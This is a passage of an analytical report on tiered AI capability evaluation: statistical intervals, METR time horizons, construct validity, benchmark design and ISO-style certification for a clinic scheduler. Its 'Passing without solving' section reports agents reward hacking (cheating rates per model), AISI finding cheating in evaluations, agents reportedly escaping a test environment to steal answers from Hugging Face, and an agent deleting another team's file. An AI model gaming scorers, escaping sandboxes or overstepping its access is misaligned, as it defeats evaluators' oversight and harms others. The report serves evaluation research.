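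The more familiar interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would be misleading here. For 18 of 20 it runs from 77% to 103%, and for 20 of 20 it shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, its supposedly 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data.

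Upper tiers will usually have the fewest tasks, because vague tasks are expensive to write and mark. Specialised benchmarks already show this pattern. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems in which some categories have fewer than three. If a scheme had 200 tasks in tier 1 and 20 in tier 4, a system that truly passed 90% in both would almost always earn tier 1 and rarely earn tier 4. It would appear to struggle with vague problems, when the only difference was the number of tasks. Evaluators who can't afford more upper-tier tasks should report such a result as undecided, not as a failure.

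Running the same 20 tasks ten times gives less information than running 200 different tasks, because a system that fails a task once will probably fail it again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in METR's data, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, allowed for similar repetition, its intervals for individual models became a median of 4.1 times wider. Tasks that are variations on one theme cause the same problem. The Wilson formula also leaves out judge error, which adds uncertainty.

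Ricker discusses retesting candidates who score in a "region of indecision" around the cut-off. She doubts that this is often feasible for people, but AI systems are easier to retest if there are fresh tasks. The system that passed 45 of 50 would be an obvious one to retest. The evaluator should fix the number of extra tasks in advance, because adding a few at a time until the interval is above 80% gives a weak system many chances to pass by luck.

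### When tiers form a ladder

A single level fully summarizes a system's results only if the tiers form a Guttman scale, meaning that any system that passes a tier also passes every tier below it. Four tiers allow 16 combinations of passes and failures, but only five fit the scale: no passes, tier 1 alone, tiers 1 and 2, tiers 1 to 3, and all four. If every system fits, "level 3" means that a system passed tiers 1 to 3 and failed tier 4. Whether systems fit has to be tested on particular systems and tasks, and the answer could change with the next generation of models. Luck will produce a few exceptions even if the tiers form a Guttman scale, so the evidence against one is more exceptions than luck would explain.

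The clinic's tiers could easily break the pattern. Suppose a system studies the records, asks the manager how much extra waiting is acceptable, and writes an excellent plan for cutting missed appointments. It passes tier 3 but fails tier 2, where it has to keep the schedule working for a week, because by Thursday it has forgotten that Tuesday's interpreter is unavailable. If it handles each change correctly 99% of the time and there are 60 changes, it has a 55% chance of finishing the week without a mistake. Tier 3 requires more judgement about what matters, but if its test only asks for a written plan, it requires much less consistency than tier 2 because nothing changes while the system works.

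The Chinese office-skills exam is a mild real example. Its Level 2 covers more advanced operations than Level 1, yet five of the seven models that Lv and colleagues tested scored higher on Level 2 in PowerPoint when they had only one attempt to write their code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 25.9% on Level 2 and 21.8% on Level 1. These differences are small, all the scores are far below the reference mark, and the levels rank work by how advanced it is rather than how well-defined it is. Still, the results suggest that an order designed for people may not hold for machines.

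One remedy is a lowest-passed-tier rule, which counts up from tier 1 and stops at the first failure. The clinic system would get tier 1, since it failed tier 2. This rule is cautious and produces a single number, but it hides the system's skill at planning. Examiners call this scoring conjunctive, because candidates have to pass each part separately. Zieky and Perie point out that the least reliable part then controls the result. With 50 tasks per tier and the Wilson rule, a system with a true pass rate of 90% in all four tiers would reach tier 4 only about 3% of the time, assuming chance affects each tier independently. With 200 tasks per tier, it would reach tier 4 almost 90% of the time.

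The alternative, compensatory scoring, lets a high score in one part make up for a low score in another. It is more reliable but a bad choice here, because the average can be a poor guide to how well a system handles vague problems. A system that passed every task in tiers 1 to 3 but only 20% in tier 4 would still average 80%.

A profile reports each tier's pass rate, interval and number of tasks. It is the most informative choice for a buyer with one kind of work in mind, who can ignore the other tiers. Its weakness is that people who want a single number will calculate their own, probably by averaging the pass rates.

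Using two axes goes further, because it addresses the reason for the skipped tier. One axis grades the problem itself and the other grades the setting:

| | Closed setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success fixed | Assign 40 patients to 40 slots | Keep the schedule working for a week |
| Test of success open | Write a plan to cut missed appointments | Carry out the plan for three months, adjusting it as needed |

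The grid doesn't rank planning against a week of rescheduling, so a system that can do only one of them no longer looks like an anomaly. Reitman's fugue also fits, in the bottom-left cell. Evaluators should still check whether systems that manage the bottom-right task also manage the other three. The grid's drawback is that it needs many tasks that run for weeks or months, which are the most expensive kind. For a new scheme, two axes with a published profile seem the best choice, with a lowest-passed-tier rule along each axis for readers who want a level.

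### An order without distances

Even a perfect set of tiers only ranks systems. The tiers are numbered evenly, but the differences in ability between them need not be equal. A system may need a small improvement to go from handling a fixed schedule to handling a changing one, and a huge improvement to go from there to handling an open-ended request, or the reverse. Statements like "the average level rose by half a tier" or "systems gain a tier every year" therefore have no clear meaning.

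Critics of AI capability charts argue that finer measures have the same defect. Showing how fast capability is growing requires a vertical axis on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Test scores don't provide this. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better than one who gets 4, but not 50% better, since the two extra questions might have been easy or very hard. The score is also only loosely related to the ability people care about. A loose relation is enough to rank two students, but measuring the gap between them requires a very tight one.

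Hours look more promising because they have a real zero and can be doubled, but they make recent progress look absurdly large. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and *how to game the metr plot* gives just under 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI. In doublings, the update was a little more than one, compared with about six from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5. The data don't show whether capability tracks hours or doublings.

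Measurement remains useful despite this argument. Rankings still hold, and people can often agree that one gap is bigger than another without putting a number on either. The argument is also a reason to prefer concrete reports, such as "kept the schedule working in 41 of 50 simulated weeks", which don't depend on a theory of capability.

### Uneven steps on the time-horizon scale

In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested METR's scale for uneven steps, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human working time rises. The reanalysis replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which all the systems share:

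log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

As in METR's curve, p is the chance of success and t is the human working time. The system's ability is a, and b is the same for every system. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 3.

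Steps of equal height on METR's chart can require very different gains in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difficulty is 5.0 for a 3-minute task, 5.2 for a 30-minute task and 8.2 for a 5-hour task. A system needs only 0.2 more ability to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but 3 more to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they have the same height on the chart.

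The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for current systems. The reanalysis also doesn't contradict the finding that horizons have grown exponentially. Its plot of each system's ability instead of its horizon, suitably rescaled, almost coincides with METR's published points. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with a slightly wrong axis label. But this is only the ability to pass tasks like METR's, so it doesn't provide the missing unit for capability in general.

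METR had addressed many of these issues before the reanalysis appeared. In January 2026 it wrote that a flexible curve that can only fall would be better than its own, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand. In a March note, METR's Alexander Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. For recent models, reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which generally left the results inside METR's very wide confidence intervals. He considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, since the suite has only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because this removed a few long research tasks on which it did very well.

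This is a good defence of METR's estimates for recent models, but less so for older ones. The reanalysis moved some systems in the 2-to-15-minute range outside METR's intervals. Barry also fitted his flexible curves to one system at a time, so they couldn't reveal a flat stretch common to all systems. He concedes the underlying point, calling human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

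Barry also found that a better performance can earn a lower score, a flaw that designers of tiers should avoid. When he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. This can't happen under the Wilson rule, because an extra pass on the same number of tasks always raises the lower end of the interval.

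Forecasts are even more sensitive to the choice of curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. A forecast of when AI systems will reach tier 4 would have less support, because a handful of tier results contains far less information than hundreds of timed tasks and there is no unit for measuring the remaining distance.

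## Whether the tiers measure what they claim to

A system can pass nearly every task in a tier, on a test long enough to rule out luck, and still lack the ability the tier is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The ability to handle ill-defined problems can't be observed directly either.

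The two main ways a test can fall short are by leaving out part of the quality it is meant to measure and by measuring something else as well. For example, a tier 3 test in which a simulated manager answers every question about trade-offs leaves out cases where the doctors contradict the manager. If half of the tier 3 tasks came with scanned handwritten records, a system that reads handwriting badly would fail them however well it handled vague requests. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because realistic tasks cover more of the quality but usually add more unrelated demands.

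### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the designers of language-model benchmarks guard against these faults. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its designers defined what it was meant to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

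| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Scores only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Uses human ratings for at least part of the score | 13.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or runs statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

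Almost half of the definitions concerned qualities whose meaning is contested, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Some benchmarks left out part of the quality because of where their questions came from. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they don't test how well a model handles harder arithmetic. Other benchmarks measured something extra. About a fifth required answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model.

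These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, which is moderate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends before most of today's agent benchmarks appeared. The result for exact matching is still directly relevant to a scheme of tiers, because exact matching requires someone to write down the right answer beforehand. In at least two-fifths of these benchmarks, then, the test of success was fixed before any model started work.

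Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the components of a quality separately and to test unrelated skills on their own. To apply this to definedness, designers would score each part of the problem that a task leaves open separately. They would also ask the system a few simple questions about the handwritten records. If it misreads the records, its failure on the tier 3 task is weak evidence that it struggles with vague problems.

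### Comparing tiers across subjects

Correlations provide another check. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a test should agree with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. To check the tiers, an evaluator could test many systems on well-defined and vague tasks in two subjects. The correlations below are invented.

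| Scores compared | If tier 3 measures the handling of vagueness | If tier 3 mostly measures knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 programming with tier 3 hospital administration | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tier 3 programming with tier 1 programming | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In practice both correlations would probably be high. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together, even in unrelated fields. It suggests that some general ability may be behind them, or that companies may work on every field before each release. In the second case, tiers would correlate across several years of models even if they measured separate abilities, so it would be better to compare systems released at about the same time.

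### The argument that scoring removes vagueness

A more basic objection is that no test could measure the upper tiers at all:

1. A system earns a tier by passing scored tasks.
2. Scoring a task requires stated criteria.
3. Stated criteria make a task well-defined.
4. Therefore no test reaches ill-defined problems.

If this is right, a system that passes tier 3 has only solved well-defined problems with vague wording.

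The practice of good benchmark designers gives the argument some support. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on thousands of hours that contributors spent writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands. Bercovich tells task authors to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun", and to leave nothing to guesswork. As a rough guide, he imagines two experts who each read the task and write a program to check solutions. The task is well specified if any solution that passes one program would also pass the other.

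The clinic's 40 appointment slots would easily meet this condition, but "cut missed appointments" would not, because one expert's program might count only missed appointments while the other's also counted the patients seen. A plan to book nobody would pass the first program and fail the second.

Bercovich's rules are well founded, because a checker that rejects sound solutions makes a capable agent look weak. When an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, he says, the checker must accept all of them or the task's author must tighten the instruction, which is usually simpler. He also admits that people rarely write a page of precise requirements before giving an agent a task. A benchmark built to his rules can therefore be an excellent test of tier 1 while containing almost nothing from the higher tiers. His two-expert condition could also help sort tasks, since a task that fails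 it for reasons other than careless writing may belong in a higher tier.

### Whether stated criteria settle the test of success

The argument depends most on its claim that stated criteria make a task well-defined. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, an aspect of the work that makes it good, from a metric, a mathematical function that puts a number on that aspect. "Acceptable to the clinic's patients" is a criterion without a metric. Two people can agree on those words and still disagree about every plan, so stating the criterion doesn't settle the test of success. A task can also be scored in at least three ways that leave its test of success unsettled for someone.

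A benchmark can give the grader criteria that it hides from the solver, as AM-Bench and HiL-Bench do. The solver then has to work out what somebody wants, which is a large part of handling vague requests. Bercovich objects to tasks that are hard only because the author withheld a fact, and describes authors who delete words from a working prompt until the models fail. He suggests putting the missing fact back into the prompt. If the task becomes easy, it was only testing whether the solver knew that fact.

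He is right about facts that the solver had no way to obtain. But if the solver could have asked for the fact or looked it up, the test was measuring its ability to do so, and a good test should produce a large improvement when the fact is restored. Hidden criteria still can't represent a problem whose answer nobody knows, because the grader always has one.

The people affected can also settle the criteria afterwards. Suppose the clinic follows a system's plan for three months, and patients and staff then say whether they are better off. The problem was ill-defined when work began, but people can often recognise a good result they couldn't have described beforehand. This method covers problems that hidden criteria miss, but it is slow, and two systems can't try their plans on the same patients under the same conditions. A system could also lower the patients' expectations instead of improving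 the service, much as Goel's designers tried to change what their clients wanted.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that "most patients approve after three months" is itself a criterion fixed in advance. This exposes a limit of the method. A vote leaves open what a good plan looks like, but somebody has already decided who votes and how to count the votes, and in a wicked problem those decisions may be what the parties dispute.

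An evaluator can ask several experts to judge the work and report how their verdicts divide. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a system either reaches a tier or doesn't, so someone has to decide whether a split panel counts as a pass. That decision doesn't make the original problem well-defined. A history teacher can mark an essay on whether a war was avoidable without settling the question, because the mark is for the quality of the reasoning. A tier awarded this way would likewise mean only that the experts found the work competent, not that the system solved the problem.

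Tests can therefore cover some ill-defined problems, including those whose criteria are unstated or still unformed, so the conclusion that they can't cover any is too strong. Tests become slower and harder to repeat as the problems become more open. Where nobody has the authority to decide what counts as success, a test can grade how a system behaves, such as whom it consults, but can't certify a solution.

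### Who structured the problem

People can also remove a task's vagueness before the test begins, when they prepare it for the model. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) calls a model's dependence on such help "anthropogenic debt" and compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon course and walks across the finish line.

Roitblat's clearest example is a set of visual puzzles by Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to name a feature that every drawing in one group has and every drawing in the other lacks. In 2018 a programmer, Kharagorgiev, applied a neural network to them, after training it on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. He also changed the task so that the network only had to choose which of two further images belonged with the first group. The network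 performed passably, but it never had to put the feature into words, and Kharagorgiev had done most of the structuring. Roitblat also cites a medical study that compared doctors with a "standalone" language model, although the researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt.

Roitblat's full list of human contributions is too broad to be useful for grading. It includes the training data and the number of layers in the network, and by that standard a student would deserve no credit for anything learned from a teacher. A tier should reflect the help given with the particular task. AI proofs in 2026 disproved his claim that models could not solve problems that need a new insight and have no known answer. But mathematicians had already stated the conjectures that those systems settled, so the proofs don't bear on his point about who formulates the problem.

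Simon made a similar point about preparing problems. To interpret an upper-tier result, an evaluator therefore needs a record of the prompt, how long someone spent refining it, and any hints given along the way. Without that record, the evaluator can't tell whether a high score is partly due to whoever wrote the prompt.

### Giving credit for framing

Most tests give no marks for formulating a problem well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) proposes several that would, including one for ill-posed problems. The solver gets a question that is worded as if it had a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one. The examiner scores whether the solver notices this, considers other ways to frame the problem, and refrains from answering confidently.

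In the clinic, a system might be given records that contain nothing about reminder calls and asked, "Patients missed 120 appointments last month; how many would reminder calls have prevented?" It would score well if it explained what is missing and suggested trying reminders with half of the patients, and badly if it answered "about 40". The same test could be given to receptionists, since Richardson and colleagues want one measure for people and machines.

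The proposal has no results yet. It does include a classification of nine kinds of AI agent by which parts of the problem-solving process they carry out. In this classification, none of them frames its own problem. Systems designed to automate science come closest because they rank hypotheses, but only within an objective that a person supplies. These are judgments about typical designs, not measurements of particular systems.

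A system could pass the probe by calling every question ill-posed, so the probe would need to include ordinary questions too. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match the computation behind its answer, so a model may write about alternative framings without using them. Noticing a bad question is also only the first step in framing a better one.

An evaluator could test how well systems frame a vague problem by separating the framing from the execution. Each candidate system would turn the same vague request into a specification, and one separate system would carry out all the specifications. The people affected would then judge the results without knowing who wrote each specification. Specifications written by professionals would go through the same procedure. Because the same system carries out every specification, differences in the results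 would come mainly from the framing.

Rittel and Webber would object that nobody can formulate a wicked problem before trying to solve it. The candidate should therefore see the early results and be allowed to revise its specification.

### Passing without solving

Roitblat also argues that a correct result doesn't show how the system produced it. The system may have cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or its environment instead of doing the task as intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

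The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The table shows the average share of runs that involved cheating for some of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

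| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, so they can't simply be subtracted from a score on another test. But models also cheat on tests that aren't designed to look for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

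Even occasional cheating can change which tier a system earns. Suppose a tier's cut-off is 80% and a system honestly solves exactly 80% of tasks. Under the Wilson rule, it would hardly ever earn the tier. If it also cheats undetected on half of the tasks it can't solve, its apparent pass rate is 90%, and with 200 tasks it would nearly always earn the tier. Adding more tasks would make this error more likely.

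Bercovich recommends asking whether an agent could get each task's reward without doing the work. A dataset he helped to compile contains 331 environments where this is possible and 3,632 recorded exploits. He advises authors to rerun a legitimate solution after each repair, because closing a loophole can make the task impossible.

It can be hard to say what counts as cheating on a vague task. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. If the agent knew the file was in use, it broke a rule to reach its goal. If it didn't know, it failed to check something the request left out, which is an ordinary failure on an underspecified task. An evaluator should record the two separately, since only the second is evidence about how the system handles missing information.

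### Training on tasks like the test

A system can also pass because its developers trained it on very similar tasks. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad faith, because benchmark questions end up in training data and researchers keep whichever methods raise the score. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers.

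This is a particular problem for the upper tiers. After training on a thousand requests like "Cut missed appointments" and their rubrics, a model may have learned that graders like plans that include a question about waiting times, a small trial and a paragraph on fairness. It could then include all three in a plan for a clinic where they make no sense. The task would still be stated as vaguely as before, but the model would be following a routine.

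Current systems seem to do more than repeat what they have practised. According to Epoch AI, models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they were probably never trained on, and they write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to check, which include most tasks in the upper tiers.

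Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which helps, but a developer can still train on tasks of the same type. A better check is to write some new tasks after a system's release, preferably based on recent events and in an unfamiliar field, and compare its scores on the old and new tasks. If a system passes 85% of the old tier 3 tasks and 60% of equally difficult new ones, the lower figure better predicts how it will handle a new vague request.

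### From the test to everyday use

Even a fair test with fresh tasks leaves out the people who will use the system. Carro and colleagues separate capability evaluations from evaluations of real-world impact, which treat the AI system's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people. A scheduler might pass every simulated week and still save the clinic no time, because the receptionist doesn't trust it and checks every change by hand.

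Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a way to collect evidence of this kind at scale. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), distinguishes three layers of evidence. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, pilots and audits show what happened in one place, and long-running studies across many sites show who benefits and who ends up with extra work. They argue that decision-makers have plenty of evidence from benchmarks but very little from long-running studies.

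FRAME plans to have thousands of people use commercial AI systems as they normally would to work through realistic scenarios. Participants would report when they reworked an answer, ignored it or gave up. Scripted conversations would cover the same scenarios without human users, and the same rubrics would be used to assess both sets of records. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into regular figures on things like rework, reliance and access for different groups.

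Comparing participants with scripts would be especially useful for a scheme of tiers. In most tests of vague instructions, the evaluator decides what is missing. FRAME's participants would leave things out naturally, and the records would show what they forgot to mention and what happened next. Evaluators could then check whether higher-tier systems caused less rework on participants' vaguest requests. If they didn't, the tier would be a poor guide for choosing a system.

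FRAME is still a proposal without results, and its evidence would come from a controlled "testing sandbox", not from live deployments. Sponsors would help design the scenarios, and participants would use stand-ins for dangerous or sensitive situations. Someone who pretends to manage a clinic for an hour doesn't have to face the patients the next day, so conflicts over what the clinic should do would probably be milder than in real life.

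Epoch AI describes one test conducted despite these difficulties: Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. One café can't provide a pass rate, and nobody can rerun its first month with another model. Epoch AI expects more tests of open-ended jobs to take this form, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of benchmarks.

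## What a capability certificate would have to state

A clinic that wants to buy a scheduler can't run 200 simulated weeks, check the marking for errors and read the logs for cheating, so it has to rely on someone else's test. Certification is the usual way to make a test trustworthy to people who didn't see it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules for bodies that certify products (ISO/IEC 17065) and people (ISO/IEC 17024).

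### From a published standard to withdrawal

HKAS's *HKCAS 013 Annex II* (2024) turns the product rules into a checklist, which Hong Kong's accreditation service uses to assess certifiers. For the clinic's scheduler, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A scheme owner publishes the tier definitions, the marking rules and the cut-offs. ISO (2012) allows the owner to be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself.
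2. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
3. The scheduler's vendor applies, and the two agree on the scope, meaning the tasks, settings and system version that the certificate will cover. The certifier has to decline if it lacks the competence to test them.
4. The certifier runs the test, or hires a laboratory that meets a separate standard for testing.
5. Someone who took no part in the testing reviews the results and decides.
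6. The certifier issues the certificate, and tells anyone who asks whether it is still valid.
7. If the scheme requires surveillance, the certifier keeps checking the product afterwards.
8. If the product stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can check it more often, narrow the scope, suspend the certificate or withdraw it.

A benchmark score covers only the fourth step. The people who write the tasks often also run the models and publish the results, and nobody has a duty to withdraw a score that turns out to be wrong.

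No established standard defines tiers of definedness, so a certifier would have nothing to certify against. ISO's rules for product certification wouldn't provide one, because they govern how certifiers behave and set no requirements for the schemes. A certifier could follow every rule and still award tiers based on a test that mostly measures something else, such as how well a system reads handwriting.

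### A product with a job description

The rules for certifying products fit an AI system better than the rules for certifying people. ISO's definition of a product includes computer programs. Copies of the same version are identical, so one test can cover a thousand installations with the same tools and settings, while every person has to take the exam. The standard for certifying people defines ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task", which excludes software. Its March 2026 edition adds requirements on AI, but only for certifiers who use AI in their own work, for instance to watch candidates for cheating.

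However, the claim on a tier certificate is the kind that certifiers make about people. A product certificate's scope identifies the product, the scheme and the dated standard it meets. For a person's certificate, ISO (2026) defines the scope as the "specific job(s), role(s) or function(s)" that the person can perform competently, which is what the clinic wants to know about a scheduler.

The Singapore Accreditation Council's *ISO/IEC 17024:2012 Checklist*, which covers the previous edition, includes several requirements that a tier scheme could borrow:

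- The certifier bases the examination on an analysis of the job. For the clinic, someone would record which changes receptionists actually deal with in a week, and how often, instead of inventing them.
- The certificate states any conditions and limitations, and always has an expiry date. A product certificate needs one only if the certification expires after a set period.
- The certifier protects the examination materials, and takes account of the risk of using them repeatedly.

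Certification of people also relies on promises that software can't make. A certified accountant can sign an agreement not to misuse the certificate, but an AI system's vendor has to sign for it, and the vendor may replace the system next month. A product certificate is probably the best fit, with three requirements taken from the rules for certifying people: a job analysis, a statement of scope and examination security.

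### A specimen certificate for tier 2

The certificate below is invented. It covers the clinic's week of cancellations and absences.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Award | Tier 2 for clinic scheduling, granted 1 December 2026 |
| Standard | Tier scheme, edition 1 (2026), with the names of the certifier and its accreditor |
| System | Scheduler 3.2, with the model build of 14 October 2026 and the vendor's standard prompt |
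| Tools | Can read and change the appointment calendar and text patients; no access to medical records or the web |
| Permitted settings | One outpatient clinic, up to 40 appointments and 30 changes a week, written constraints, messages in English |
| Test | 200 different simulated weeks, one attempt each; a week passes if the system breaks no constraint; assessors read every log for cheating |
| Score | 180 weeks passed (90%), 95% interval 85–93%; the lower end must exceed 80% |
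| Human help allowed | A receptionist answers up to five factual questions a day; nobody corrects the schedule |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if a change requires a retest |
| Exclusions | Judging medical urgency; choosing which constraint to break when no schedule can meet them all; any claim about safety, privacy or the number of missed appointments |

The score gives the clinic much more information than the tier. If real weeks resemble the simulated ones, a 90% pass rate means about five bad weeks a year, with an interval of about four to eight. With "Tier 2" alone, the clinic would know only to expect fewer than about ten.

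The limits on settings serve the same purpose as the operational design domain of a self-driving car. The limit on human help matters just as much, because if the receptionist could correct the schedule during the test, the score would measure the receptionist and the system together. A clinic that left the system alone over a weekend would then get worse results than those on the certificate.

The exclusion for conflicting constraints marks where tier 2 ends. Every simulated week has at least one valid schedule, but a real week may have none if two clinicians fall ill on the same day. Someone then has to decide whose appointment matters less. That is a tier 3 decision, because the written constraints no longer determine what counts as success. The system should stop and ask, and the certifier would need separate tasks to check that it does.

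### What should trigger a retest

Under the product rules, the certifier has to consider any change that affects the certification, including new information that turns up later. It can then order a new evaluation, or record why none is necessary. For tiers, the responses might be:

| What happens | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model version | Repeat the whole test, because a better average can hide new failures |
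| The vendor adds or changes a tool | Test the tasks that the tool affects and a sample of the others, and check for new ways to cheat |
| A larger clinic wants to use the system | Test the larger setting before extending the scope |
| Tasks leaked before the test | Suspend the certificate and test again with new tasks |
| Tasks leak after the test | Keep the certificate for the unchanged version, but replace the tasks before testing another |
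| Surveillance finds too many bad weeks, or cheating that the assessors missed | Suspend the certificate during an investigation |

A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can change the model without the clinic noticing, so the vendor has to agree to report changes. ISO gives such an agreement as an example of a condition for certification.

Surveillance works better when certifiers combine data from several clinics. Suppose a certifier checks ten real weeks from one clinic and investigates if the system failed in three or more. If the system still passes 90% of weeks, the certifier has a 7% chance of investigating needlessly. If the pass rate has dropped to 70%, the certifier has only a 62% chance of noticing. With 50 weeks from five similar clinics and a threshold of ten or more failed weeks, the chance of a needless investigation falls to about 2% and the chance of noticing the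 drop rises to 96%.

New models arrive so quickly that certificates could be obsolete almost immediately. In February 2026 Anthropic was assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and by November evaluators were testing Opus 5.5, with at least two versions in between. If a vendor replaces its model every 12 weeks and certification takes 10 weeks after each release, customers who always use the newest version would be using a certified model only a sixth of the time. Cutting certification to three weeks would raise that to three-quarters. Certifiers could eliminate this delay by testing models before release, if vendors gave them access. Customers could also keep using the certified version, but they would miss improvements and perhaps security fixes.

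Certification normally moves far more slowly. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, allows 36 months to move to the new edition of the standard for certifying people. The standard for certifying products dates from 2012, and in October DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, was still collecting comments on the final draft of its successor.

### Illinois audits and European conformity assessment

Some existing arrangements resemble parts of a tier certificate. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, a duty that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, it applies to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

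Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls. Among other obligations, the developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its framework, but this doesn't show that its model can do a particular job or that the thresholds are sensible.

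The bill does contain useful rules for certifiers. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. For each new or substantially modified model, the developer must state the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. These disclosures are close to a statement of scope, but the developer writes them, and its own framework determines when a modification is substantial.

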